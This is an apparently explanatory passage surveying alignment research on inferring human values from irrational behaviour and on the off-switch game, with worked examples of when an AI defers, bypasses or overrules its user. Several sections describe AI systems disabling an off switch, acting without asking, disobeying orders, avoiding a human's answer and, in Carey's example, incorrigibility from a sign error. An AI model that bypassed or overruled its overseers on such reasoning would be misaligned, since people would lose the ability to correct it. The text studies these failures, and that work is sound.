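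The explanation a friend of Maya's would give is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of someone's values would have to include many details like this. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the useless explanations over the sensible one.

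Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three explanations are among the simplest, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex. Even if they are wrong about that, simplicity can't be used to choose between the sensible explanation and its mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and pursues it exactly backwards, because they also prove that the two are about equally simple.

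Their poker example is less artificial. Alice has a hand that only an unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, given the probabilities, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites. In real life, we would find out which one she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that helps only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

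Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He calls his version of the problem easy because it removes the practical obstacles: the machine has unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in every situation, and it only needs a reasonable approximation of what she wants. It is still hard to say which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. A machine that models her perfectly and acts on that model will only do what she would have done, including her mistakes. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans also warn that a misspecified human model may predict behaviour well and still contain the wrong values.

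### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they include ideas about what counts as a mistake. A machine would need some of them too. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, since a positive, finite β excludes the anti-rational and indifferent explanations from the start.

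But human judgement is not a complete guide. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, in which people disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer.

Even with the right model of the human, each kind of data leaves part of the reward function undetermined. If someone never makes errors, her comparisons show only the order of her preferences. If she is noisily rational and the machine knows β, they also show how large the differences are, because a 73 per cent preference means a gap of one β. Demonstrations can leave more undetermined. Suppose a robot gets a point for each step towards the kitchen and loses a point for each step back. Without discounting, these points add up to the same total on any route between the same two places, so adding them to the reward does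 not change which route is best. Someone who demonstrates the best route has not shown whether she values the progress or only the arrival. Joar Skalse and colleagues have developed a general theory of which reward functions each kind of data cannot distinguish.

Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the person's preferences. Their method requires the designer to list the right biases in advance. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues studied people who misunderstand how the machine they are operating responds, and found that learning the misunderstanding made the inferred reward more accurate.

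In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases without listing them in advance. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss an early version of the work, the method starts with a flexible planner that is close to noisily rational and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Another version first learns the planner from tasks in which the machine is told the reward. Both versions still depend on an assumption about people, either that they are nearly rational or that they make the same kinds of mistakes in different tasks. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning general biases without such assumptions is difficult.

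### How badly a wrong model distorts the reward

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various kinds of irrationality, in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving task. They compared a robot that was told which kind of irrationality the person had with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed the robot's inference about reward far more than any difference between the kinds of irrationality did. When the robot was told the kind, an irrational person could be more informative than a perfectly rational one.

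One of their examples is a person who looks at most four steps ahead. She walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't notice a larger one further off. Suppose the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 10, ignoring the effort of walking. A robot that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 would expect her to choose the near reward about once in 8,100 times. After seeing her do so once, it raises the odds that the two rewards are equal, rather than 1 and 10, by a factor of about 4,000. A robot that knew she was short-sighted would learn nothing about the far reward from her walk, and could still ask her about it.

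Her bias is a large departure from the model. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that tiny departures can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Their machine chooses the reward function under which the observed behaviour is most probable. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the machine's human model in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

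Hong and colleagues change the person's behaviour only at the exact angles in the data. A very narrow spike in probability at 12.3 degrees hardly affects how she steers overall, but it completely changes how well each reward function explains a recording in which she steered at 12.3 degrees. They do not expect real people to have biases that match the data this perfectly.

### Mistaking means for ends

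A more ordinary error, mistaking means for ends, can cause serious trouble in some environments. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how standard preference learning makes this error.

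The usual method shows people short clips of an AI's behaviour and assumes that they judge each clip only by the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider what is likely to follow the clip. A clip that ends with the AI holding a key looks good because the key opens a door. The learning algorithm doesn't account for that expectation, so it adds the value of opening the door to the reward for getting the key. If each comparison is between single steps from the same starting point, and there are enough comparisons to link all the situations, the learned reward is exactly the expected future value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and expected future value.

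The main example has three states. In the common state, nothing happens for a long time. An intermediate state carries a penalty of 1 point and leads to the goal, which is worth many points and leads back to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 50 points and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 at each step. A cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 49 points, or 0.48 per step.

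Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Under this reward, completing cycles earns 51 points every 102 steps, or 0.5 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The AI therefore stays there permanently, and the person loses a point at every step. An error of 2 points in one state leads to the worst possible result, even though the goal is worth 50.

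This happens when people can reach the good outcome only rarely, while an AI can repeat or prolong the step before it. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung, where its learned reward was high. Marklund and colleagues also give a more practical, hypothetical example, in which an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder repeatedly gets patients to resist a compulsion for one minute, without building up to the longer periods that would cure them. They prove in general that single-step comparisons turn expected future value into reward, but they prove only for the three-state example that this leads to the worst possible result. They leave tests in realistic environments to later work.

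### Raters who misjudge what the AI can do

People who look ahead also have to guess how well the AI will perform. A rater may prefer that a self-driving car take a short road along a cliff rather than a longer inland road, because she thinks the car drives well. If the car learns from her preference but steers less precisely than she expects, it may go over the edge. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) therefore models a rater who judges each action by how well she expects the AI to perform afterwards.

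The first test of the consequences used simulated raters and a 7-by-7 grid. The agent earned 200 points for reaching the goal, lost 200 for entering either of two cliff squares, and lost 1 for any other move. It made random moves at a fixed rate, and each rater had her own belief about that rate. The table shows the average score after training.

| Rater's belief about random moves | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
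|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents scored best when the rater's belief about them was accurate. The fourth, which made 10 per cent of its moves at random, did best with a rater who thought it made no random moves. Overconfident raters did harm mainly when the agent was clumsy, because it learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off.

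Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether real people's beliefs affect their ratings. One group first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. The control group did not differ significantly from either. The researchers recruited 259 people, but attention checks removed 113 of them. The final analysis used 46 people per group and included only answers in which participants said they were extremely confident. The result is good evidence that beliefs about the AI can influence ratings, but not of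 how much they do so in ordinary RLHF. To address this, Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the AI's limits and showing them its current behaviour.

### Whether a rough model is good enough

Defenders of value learning can reply that a human model doesn't have to be perfect, as long as improving it also improves the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove this under an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If c is 0.1 and the average divergence is 0.05,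 the expected squared error is at most 1, and halving the divergence halves this limit.

The spiky steering behaviour violates the condition, and so does a simple navigation problem that Hong and colleagues found. But many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments. In grid worlds and the video game Lunar Lander, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward, and they found the same with demonstrations from real people. Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero offers practical support too, since it gave real players useful help with building Minecraft houses using a human model based on only 18 recorded sessions.

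This is a good answer to the worry that every small modelling error is fatal, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a single true reward function if the machine had the right human model, and they describe whether it would as a separate question. Their limit also applies only to the numbers in the reward function, not to the resulting behaviour. They acknowledge that in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large loss, and Marklund and colleagues' three-state example is one such environment.

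The other part of the reply is that models of humans can keep improving. As Christiano understands him, Russell accepts that goal inference may be hard in the limit but thinks cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that the best current model is always good enough for the AI systems of the day. Christiano finds this plausible mainly if the arrangement has to last only a short time, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. In the second case, people would rely on AI systems to work out which human choices are mistakes, and those systems would need their own normative assumptions to do so.

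## Deciding whether to act, ask or stop

Even a rough model of how people choose can help a machine judge when to leave a choice to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study the simplest form of this judgement in the off-switch game. A robot has a plan, and a person can switch the robot off before it acts, unless the robot disables the switch first. The person knows what the plan is worth to her but cannot write down her whole reward function, so the robot has only a probability distribution over the plan's value.

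### The three moves

The robot moves first. It can carry out its plan without asking the person, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the plan and waiting for her to allow it or press the off switch. Both players receive the same reward, U if the plan goes ahead and 0 if it does not.

| Robot's move | Reward if she would allow the plan | Reward if she would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
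| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows a plan worth U. The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes a rational person, who allows the plan if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Deferring to her yields U when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, so the robot avoids every loss it would risk by acting and keeps every gain it would give up by switching itself off. Δ is the smaller of these two advantages. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, even if it is 99 per cent sure the plan is good.

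The proof relies on the connection between her choice and U. Suppose instead that lightning might switch the robot off, so that the plan would go ahead with probability p regardless of U. Leaving the switch connected would then be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. A robot therefore has nothing to gain by waiting for a person if it models her choice as equally unrelated to U.

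According to Corollary 1, if the robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the person is rational, and even then it only ties with the robot's best alternative. If the robot is certain that the plan is worth 40 points and expects the person to reject it 5 per cent of the time, deferring loses 2 points on average. To be certain of U, the robot must be certain of the facts as well as her values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with perfect knowledge of what she wants could still lack information she has, and so choose a plan she knows to be disastrous.

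### Booking a hotel for Alice

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 points to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks and Alice never makes a mistake, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking, so Δ is 8.

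Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, however much is at stake. She approves a good booking with probability 1 − e and a bad one, worth −20 on average, with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 30 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 18 − 26e.

This is more than 10 only if *e* is below 8/26, or about 31 per cent. If the question also takes up *c* points' worth of Alice's time, Rob should ask only when *c* is less than 8 − 26*e*. If Alice is never wrong, the limit is 8 points. If she is wrong one time in five, it falls to 2.8.

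Suppose next that Rob has learned more about Alice's tastes and now believes the value lies between 20 and 60. Booking is worth 40. If Alice never errs, she will always approve, so deferring is also worth 40 and Δ is 0. If she errs with probability e, deferring is worth only 40 × (1 − e). Any chance of error, or any downside to asking, makes it better for Rob to book without her.

Neth adds a case between these two, in which the value lies between −10 and 90.

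| Rob's belief about the value | Booking at once | Deferring to a faultless Alice | Booking at once is better if Alice errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | More than 31% of the time |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | More than 1.2% of the time |
| 20 to 60 | 40 | 40 | At all |

In Neth's example, Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel. If she answers correctly 98 times in 100, she is still not reliable enough for Rob to leave the decision to her. Even if she were always right, it would not be worth asking her if that meant losing a single point.

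### When people err less over bigger stakes

The 31 per cent limit assumes that Alice is as likely to err when the stakes are high as when they are low. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead analyse a noisily rational person, who allows a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). With β = 10, Alice would wrongly reject a hotel worth 5 points 38 per cent of the time but wrongly approve one worth −40 only 2 per cent of the time.

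Over the range from −40 to 60, an Alice with a β of 10 errs in about 14 per cent of cases. Her errors lower the value of deferring from 18 to 16.5, whereas the same number of errors spread evenly would lower it to 14.4. Rob should keep asking her unless her β is above about 43, at which point she would approve a hotel worth −40 more than a quarter of the time. But a person who is reliable enough for one decision may not be for another. Over the range from −10 to 90, deferring to the Alice with a β of 10 is worth only 39.5, so Rob should book that hotel without asking.

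For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 of the paper divides the incentive into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her probability of allowing the plan rises as the plan gets better, and C is the event that she overrules whatever the robot would have done alone. The first part is what the robot gains because her choices depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second part is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. If she decides by tossing a coin, π′ is zero and P(C) is one half, so Δ is −|μ|/2, and the robot should ignore her unless it has no preference between acting and stopping.

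Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because there is little doubt about what the car should do and a toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with its driving. They add that the argument depends on the passenger's reasoning ability and would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

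A designer could try to make a robot more deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which the robot received a noisy estimate of each customer's preferences. When the robot trusted the estimate too little, it had more incentive to defer but produced less value for customers. The loss was larger when the robot had more plans to choose from, because neglecting what it knew about a customer also made it worse at picking a plan to propose. They conclude that underconfidence will make a robot ineffective, although an overconfident robot will be hard to correct.

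They also acknowledge that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their model. If it had another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

### Any belief and any pattern of errors

The normal distribution and the noisy-choice formula are convenient assumptions but not essential ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the robot's best move depends on just five numbers, whatever its belief and however the person errs. These are the probability that the plan is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the person's probability of choosing correctly in each case.

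Acting is better than deferring if the gains Alice would wrongly block outweigh the losses she would rightly prevent. In Rob's original problem, good bookings add 0.6 × 30 = 18 points to the average and bad ones subtract 0.4 × 20 = 8, so booking without asking is worth 10. If Alice rejects every bad hotel but also half of the good ones, deferring is worth 9, so Rob should book without asking. If she approves every good hotel and half of the bad ones, deferring is worth 14, so Rob should ask. If she approves everything, deferring is worth 10, the same as not asking, so Rob should worry more about Alice being overcautious than careless when making this decision.

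*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game further and describes the human with two probabilities, the probability that she prefers the action to the off switch and the probability that she acts rationally. If a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, and the robot would act if it couldn't defer, it should defer to her exactly when she is more likely to be right than it is.

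Wängberg and colleagues reach their result by treating a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that this picture of human error is counterintuitive and that the robot in the model never learns anybody's preferences. The first objection doesn't affect the formula, because a person choosing between two options can only err by picking the worse one. The second is more serious, because the robot needs some way to get the five numbers.

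Benavoli and colleagues propose an alternative in which the human first gives the robot a set of her choices, such as which of two risottos with different amounts of butter she prefers. The robot fits a statistical model to these choices and then decides whether to make a new recipe, ask her about it or do nothing. Its uncertainty comes from having limited data, so the designer doesn't have to set it by hand. Benavoli and colleagues find that the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is still uncertain about her preferences, and that she has no incentive to lie to it. But the robot can learn only the order of her preferences from error-free comparisons, while Δ depends on how much she stands to gain or lose, so the robot has to take those amounts partly from its prior.

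### Valuing information and giving up control

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning behind Theorem 1 as "exactly analogous" to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of that theorem in 1967. If an agent will learn one of several possible facts before it chooses, each fact has a best option given that fact, and the expected values of these options can be averaged, weighted by the probabilities of the facts. This average is at least the expected value of the best option now, because the agent could always ignore what it learns and choose that option anyway.

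Neth points out that this holds only for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule. A designer might deliberately build a machine that doesn't maximise expected value, because many people care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than expected value allows and may want their machines to do the same. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, one theory that allows for this caution, starts from the worst possible outcome and gives reduced weight to the chances of doing better.

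A small example shows how such a machine could refuse free information. Suppose a booking is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and Alice's answer is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Deferring to her leads to −10 with probability 10 per cent, 0 with 50 per cent and 10 with 40 per cent, an expected value of 3. A risk-averse Rob might square the probability of reaching each higher value. It starts from −10, adds 10 × 0.9² for the chance of reaching at least 0, and 10 × 0.4² for the chance of reaching 10. The total is −0.3, which is worse than the 0 it gets by doing nothing. Rob therefore prefers not to hear Alice's answer, although it would follow the answer if it heard it.

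In this example Rob's refusal leads it to do nothing, which isn't the behaviour that makes people worry about off switches. But uncertainty was supposed to give Rob a reason to consult her, and it no longer does. Neth makes a similar point about machines that use ranges of probabilities when they have too little evidence for a single probability. If they are averse to this kind of ambiguity, they may also avoid information.

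The condition about Bayes' rule is also hard to meet, because exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard in general. No known method does it quickly in every case, and even approximating it is NP-hard. An advanced machine would probably also realise that its own hardware or software could fail. If it gives any probability to updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information. Neth's argument doesn't show how common such situations are. A machine with a very small chance of updating wrongly would refuse only when the information was worth little to it or a faulty update could do great harm.

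Neth's other objection, which applies even to a machine that meets all of Good's conditions, is that Alice's answer may be misleading. Rob might mishear it, or Alice might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. In the case where the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, a 2 per cent chance of a misleading answer makes deferring worth 39.7, less than the 40 from booking at once.

Good's theorem still holds here, because learning Alice's answer is different from deferring to it. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would have no reason not to listen. Even if she said no, Rob would still think there was a 16 per cent chance that she wanted the hotel, and booking it would be worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob would book it regardless of her answer. But when a "no" from Alice takes effect automatically, as it would with a real off switch, Rob has a reason to avoid asking.

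A defender of the proposal could answer that a machine should overrule people who are probably wrong, as the car should with the toddler. Neth agrees that this looks acceptable if the machine has a reasonable prior. But designers were supposed to make the machine uncertain so that they wouldn't have to write down the correct reward function, and the correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down. In one of Russell's examples, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If a strange prior makes the machine confident that people would like the plan, and it somewhat doubts that their objections are sincere, it may go ahead without asking.

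In the result that Neth attacks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the incentive to defer depends on the person choosing well enough. In the original hotel problem, Rob keeps asking Alice as long as she is wrong less than 30 per cent of the time. Neth refutes the stronger hope that a designer could prove in advance that a machine will always defer. Such a proof may need assumptions so idealised that no real machine meets them. Neth also doubts that failures would be rare in practice, because people often send misleading signals about what they want, and notes that a single failure could be irreversible.

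### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the hotel example, Alice knows what the booking is worth to her. People who supervise AI systems often don't know what an action is worth, because the system has read files or run tests that they haven't seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player private information. The human and the AI still share the same reward, and the paper assumes that the human is perfectly rational and that asking her doesn't itself reduce the reward.

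In the first example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files. If nobody runs the code, the reward is 0.

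| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A user with version 1.0 can't tell which code the assistant has, so she expects a reward of −1, the average of 3 and −5, and refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects an average of 2 and agrees. The expected reward for the two players is therefore 1.

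The assistant and user do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The expected reward is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The extra 0.75 comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have refused because it might have been modern. So an assistant that wants exactly what a perfectly rational user wants can still have a reason to bypass her.

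Garber and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the assistant's observations add nothing to the user's. There is then an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always defers, even if the user doesn't know everything about the situation. The original game is one such case. In the reverse case, where the user's observations add nothing to the assistant's, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never defers.

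Garber and colleagues use a second version of the example to show that giving the user more information does not always make the assistant defer more. This version has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first, the user can see only the first digit of her version number. The assistant does best by asking every time. A user who sees a 1 refuses, because the average reward for agreeing is −0.75, and a user who sees a 2 agrees. The expected reward is (3 + 3)/6, or 1.

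Suppose the user can now see the whole version number. If the assistant still asks every time, she refuses only on version 1.0, and the expected reward rises to (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6, or about 1.17. It rises further, to about 1.33, if the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, which is half as often as it asks the less-informed user. When asked, the user can safely agree if she has version 1.1 and knows to refuse if she has version 1.0, so the code runs in every case except the one worth −5.

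In both examples, the user can work out which code the assistant has from its choice to ask. If a separate channel lets the assistant tell the user everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always defers. But a limited channel can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

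They also consider a user who draws no conclusions from the assistant's decision to ask. Giving her better information can still make the assistant defer to her less, and can even lower the reward that both players receive.

Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that bypasses its user only when this increases her reward can still be worrying, because the reward in such a model may not capture everything she cares about. In the second example, she might gladly give up a sixth of a point per decision to keep control of the switch. They don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. They also keep the original game's assumption that human feedback is free, which Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 to be necessary for that game's main results.

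### Making a question count as a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a situation where the human and the AI each have private information and asking carries a penalty. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the human operator cannot see from the floor. For an operator who cares about accidents, the grab is worth −840 on average if the bracket is damaged and 430 if it is sound. The penalty for asking is 100.

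Before the robot says anything, the operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard like this, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would allow it. If she treats a question from the robot as a routine request, she will still allow it when asked. The robot can predict this, so it knows that asking would lose 100 points without changing her decision. It goes ahead without asking, even though it knows about the bracket and she would want to stop it if she knew too.

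If she and the robot both understand that it asks only when it has found a hazard, she learns of the danger from the question itself and stops the grab. The robot doesn't know her priorities either. It gives a probability of one half to her wanting the grab to go ahead regardless, in which case asking achieves nothing. Even so, this rule gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points per decision over never asking. The rule is worth having as long as the robot thinks the probability that she would stop a dangerous grab is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent.

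Without the shared rule, the operator would intervene only if she already put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34 per cent. She could learn of the hazard from a single accident, because in Tong's example 90 per cent of hazardous grabs topple the stack or drop the item, and this never happens when the bracket is sound. The robot could also teach her what its questions mean by asking every time it finds a hazard. Tong assumes that she takes a question into account only from the next round on, so the first dangerous grab still goes ahead, and the robot loses 100 points for a warning she does not yet understand. Tong suggests that designers make a robot's questions credible from the start, or keep them rare enough that an operator will take each one as a sign of trouble.

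## Deciding whether to obey an order, and what a wrong reward model does

When a robot asks a person what to do, the answer may be wrong, so the robot has to decide whether to follow it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this decision.

In their model, a person gives an order in each round, and the robot hears it and then chooses an action. The reward of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how salty or creamy a dish is. The weights never change, and only the person knows them. She is noisily rational, so some of her orders are mistakes. The robot's obedience is the probability that it does what she ordered. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns, on average, by choosing for itself:

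autonomy advantage = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action].

### What a robot gains by disobeying

Suppose Maya orders soup or risotto every evening. Soup is worth 1 point more to her than risotto, but with β = 1 she orders it only 73 per cent of the time. The robot starts with even odds on which she prefers. If she orders soup on 7 of the first 10 evenings, the odds that she prefers soup rise to 55 to 1. On the eleventh evening she orders risotto. The odds fall only to 20 to 1, so the robot makes soup anyway.

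Once the robot is practically certain, it makes soup every evening. Its obedience is then 73 per cent and its autonomy advantage is 0.27 points per evening. If β were 2, Maya would order soup only 62 per cent of the time, and the advantage would eventually reach 0.38, but the robot would take longer to learn what she likes. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

A robot with a correct model provably never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The robot hears the order before it acts and can always choose to obey, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to be better. Because its model is correct, those expectations are right on average.

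Such a robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. In that case, every reward function that fits her orders so far makes her latest order the best action, so the average of those functions does too. If she sometimes errs, a robot whose prior includes the true reward weights will eventually estimate them well enough to detect her mistakes.

In the simulations, Milli and colleagues drew ten weights at random for each run. Every round offered ten actions with ten random features each, and the simulated person had a β of 2. The robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders. By then its autonomy advantage was as high as possible.

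To save computation, this robot used maximum likelihood: it ignored the prior and chose the weights that made the person's orders most probable. This also makes a robot more obedient at the start. Suppose the prior gives a 95 per cent chance that Maya prefers soup, and she first orders risotto. A Bayesian robot's odds on soup fall from 19:1 to 7:1, so it makes soup. The maximum-likelihood robot makes risotto, because her order is more probable if she prefers risotto. Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood robot will follow a noisily rational person's first order whenever any other robot that acts on inferred weights would.

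The maximum likelihood robot also acts the same way if its designers get β, the assumed noise level in people's choices, wrong. The error multiplies all the reward weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A Bayesian robot's action can depend on β. If its prior odds are 19 to 1 that Maya prefers risotto and she then orders soup on 7 evenings out of 10, it will make soup if it assumes a β of 1 and risotto if it assumes a β of 2. But maximum likelihood protects only against errors in the noise level. It still assumes that people are noisily rational, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people aren't.

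### When the model leaves something out

Suppose instead that Maya never makes a mistake. She wants soup when she eats alone and risotto when a certain friend comes to dinner. The robot's model leaves out the friend. It assumes that Maya either always prefers soup by 1 point or always prefers risotto by 1 point.

The friend comes on 45 of 100 evenings, so Maya orders soup 55 times and risotto 45 times. A robot that assumes a β of 1 now gives odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, that she prefers soup. From then on it makes soup every evening, overruling Maya's correct order whenever the friend comes. Its autonomy advantage is −0.45 points per evening. More evidence will not help, because the robot's prior gives the true reward function a probability of zero.

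When Milli and colleagues removed features from their simulated robot's model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and could earn less than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than the correct model would have, because a surprising order then made sense under more reward functions. The robot still eventually reached the maximum autonomy advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

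In the worst case, no version of the robot's reward model can explain an order. Suppose the robot can make a curry mild, medium or hot, and its model scores each one by multiplying spiciness by a single weight. Hot is best if the weight is positive, and mild if it is negative. No weight makes medium the best choice, so the robot will never serve a medium curry, however often Maya orders one. Milli and colleagues call such an order dominated.

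A robot can use dominated orders as a warning sign that its reward model is missing features. For an initial period, it obeys every order and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. With a good model, it should nearly always find that it would have. If it finds too many orders it would not have followed, it concludes that features are missing and obeys from then on. Otherwise, it begins to act on its own estimates. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

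The test works best when the robot's model is very poor. If there are ten actions and the robot sees only one feature, only the actions with the most and the least of it can ever be best, so about 80 per cent of Maya's orders will be dominated if they depend on other things. But if the robot sees nine or more independent features, every action is best under some set of weights. A robot that lacks just one of ten relevant features would therefore pass the test whatever she ordered. So would the robot that knows nothing about Maya's friend, because soup is best under one of its hypotheses and risotto under the other. Extra features make a robot more obedient, but they also make this test less likely to detect that something is missing.

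### A reward function with the wrong sign

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) puts the error in the formula that turns θ into rewards. His machine chooses between a safe plan, worth 1 point, and a risky plan, worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50.

There is a 90 per cent chance that the machine has the correct formula. Otherwise a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine uses 2 + 52θ, under which the risky plan is worth 2 or 54. The machine does not consider that its formula might be wrong.

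A faulty machine takes the risky plan whatever the human tells it, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It is uncertain about θ, as the proposal requires, but no value of θ would change its choice. In 5 per cent of games (0.1 × 0.5), the formula is wrong and θ is 1, so the machine loses 50 points. These games contribute −2.5 to the average, and all the other games together can't make up for that.

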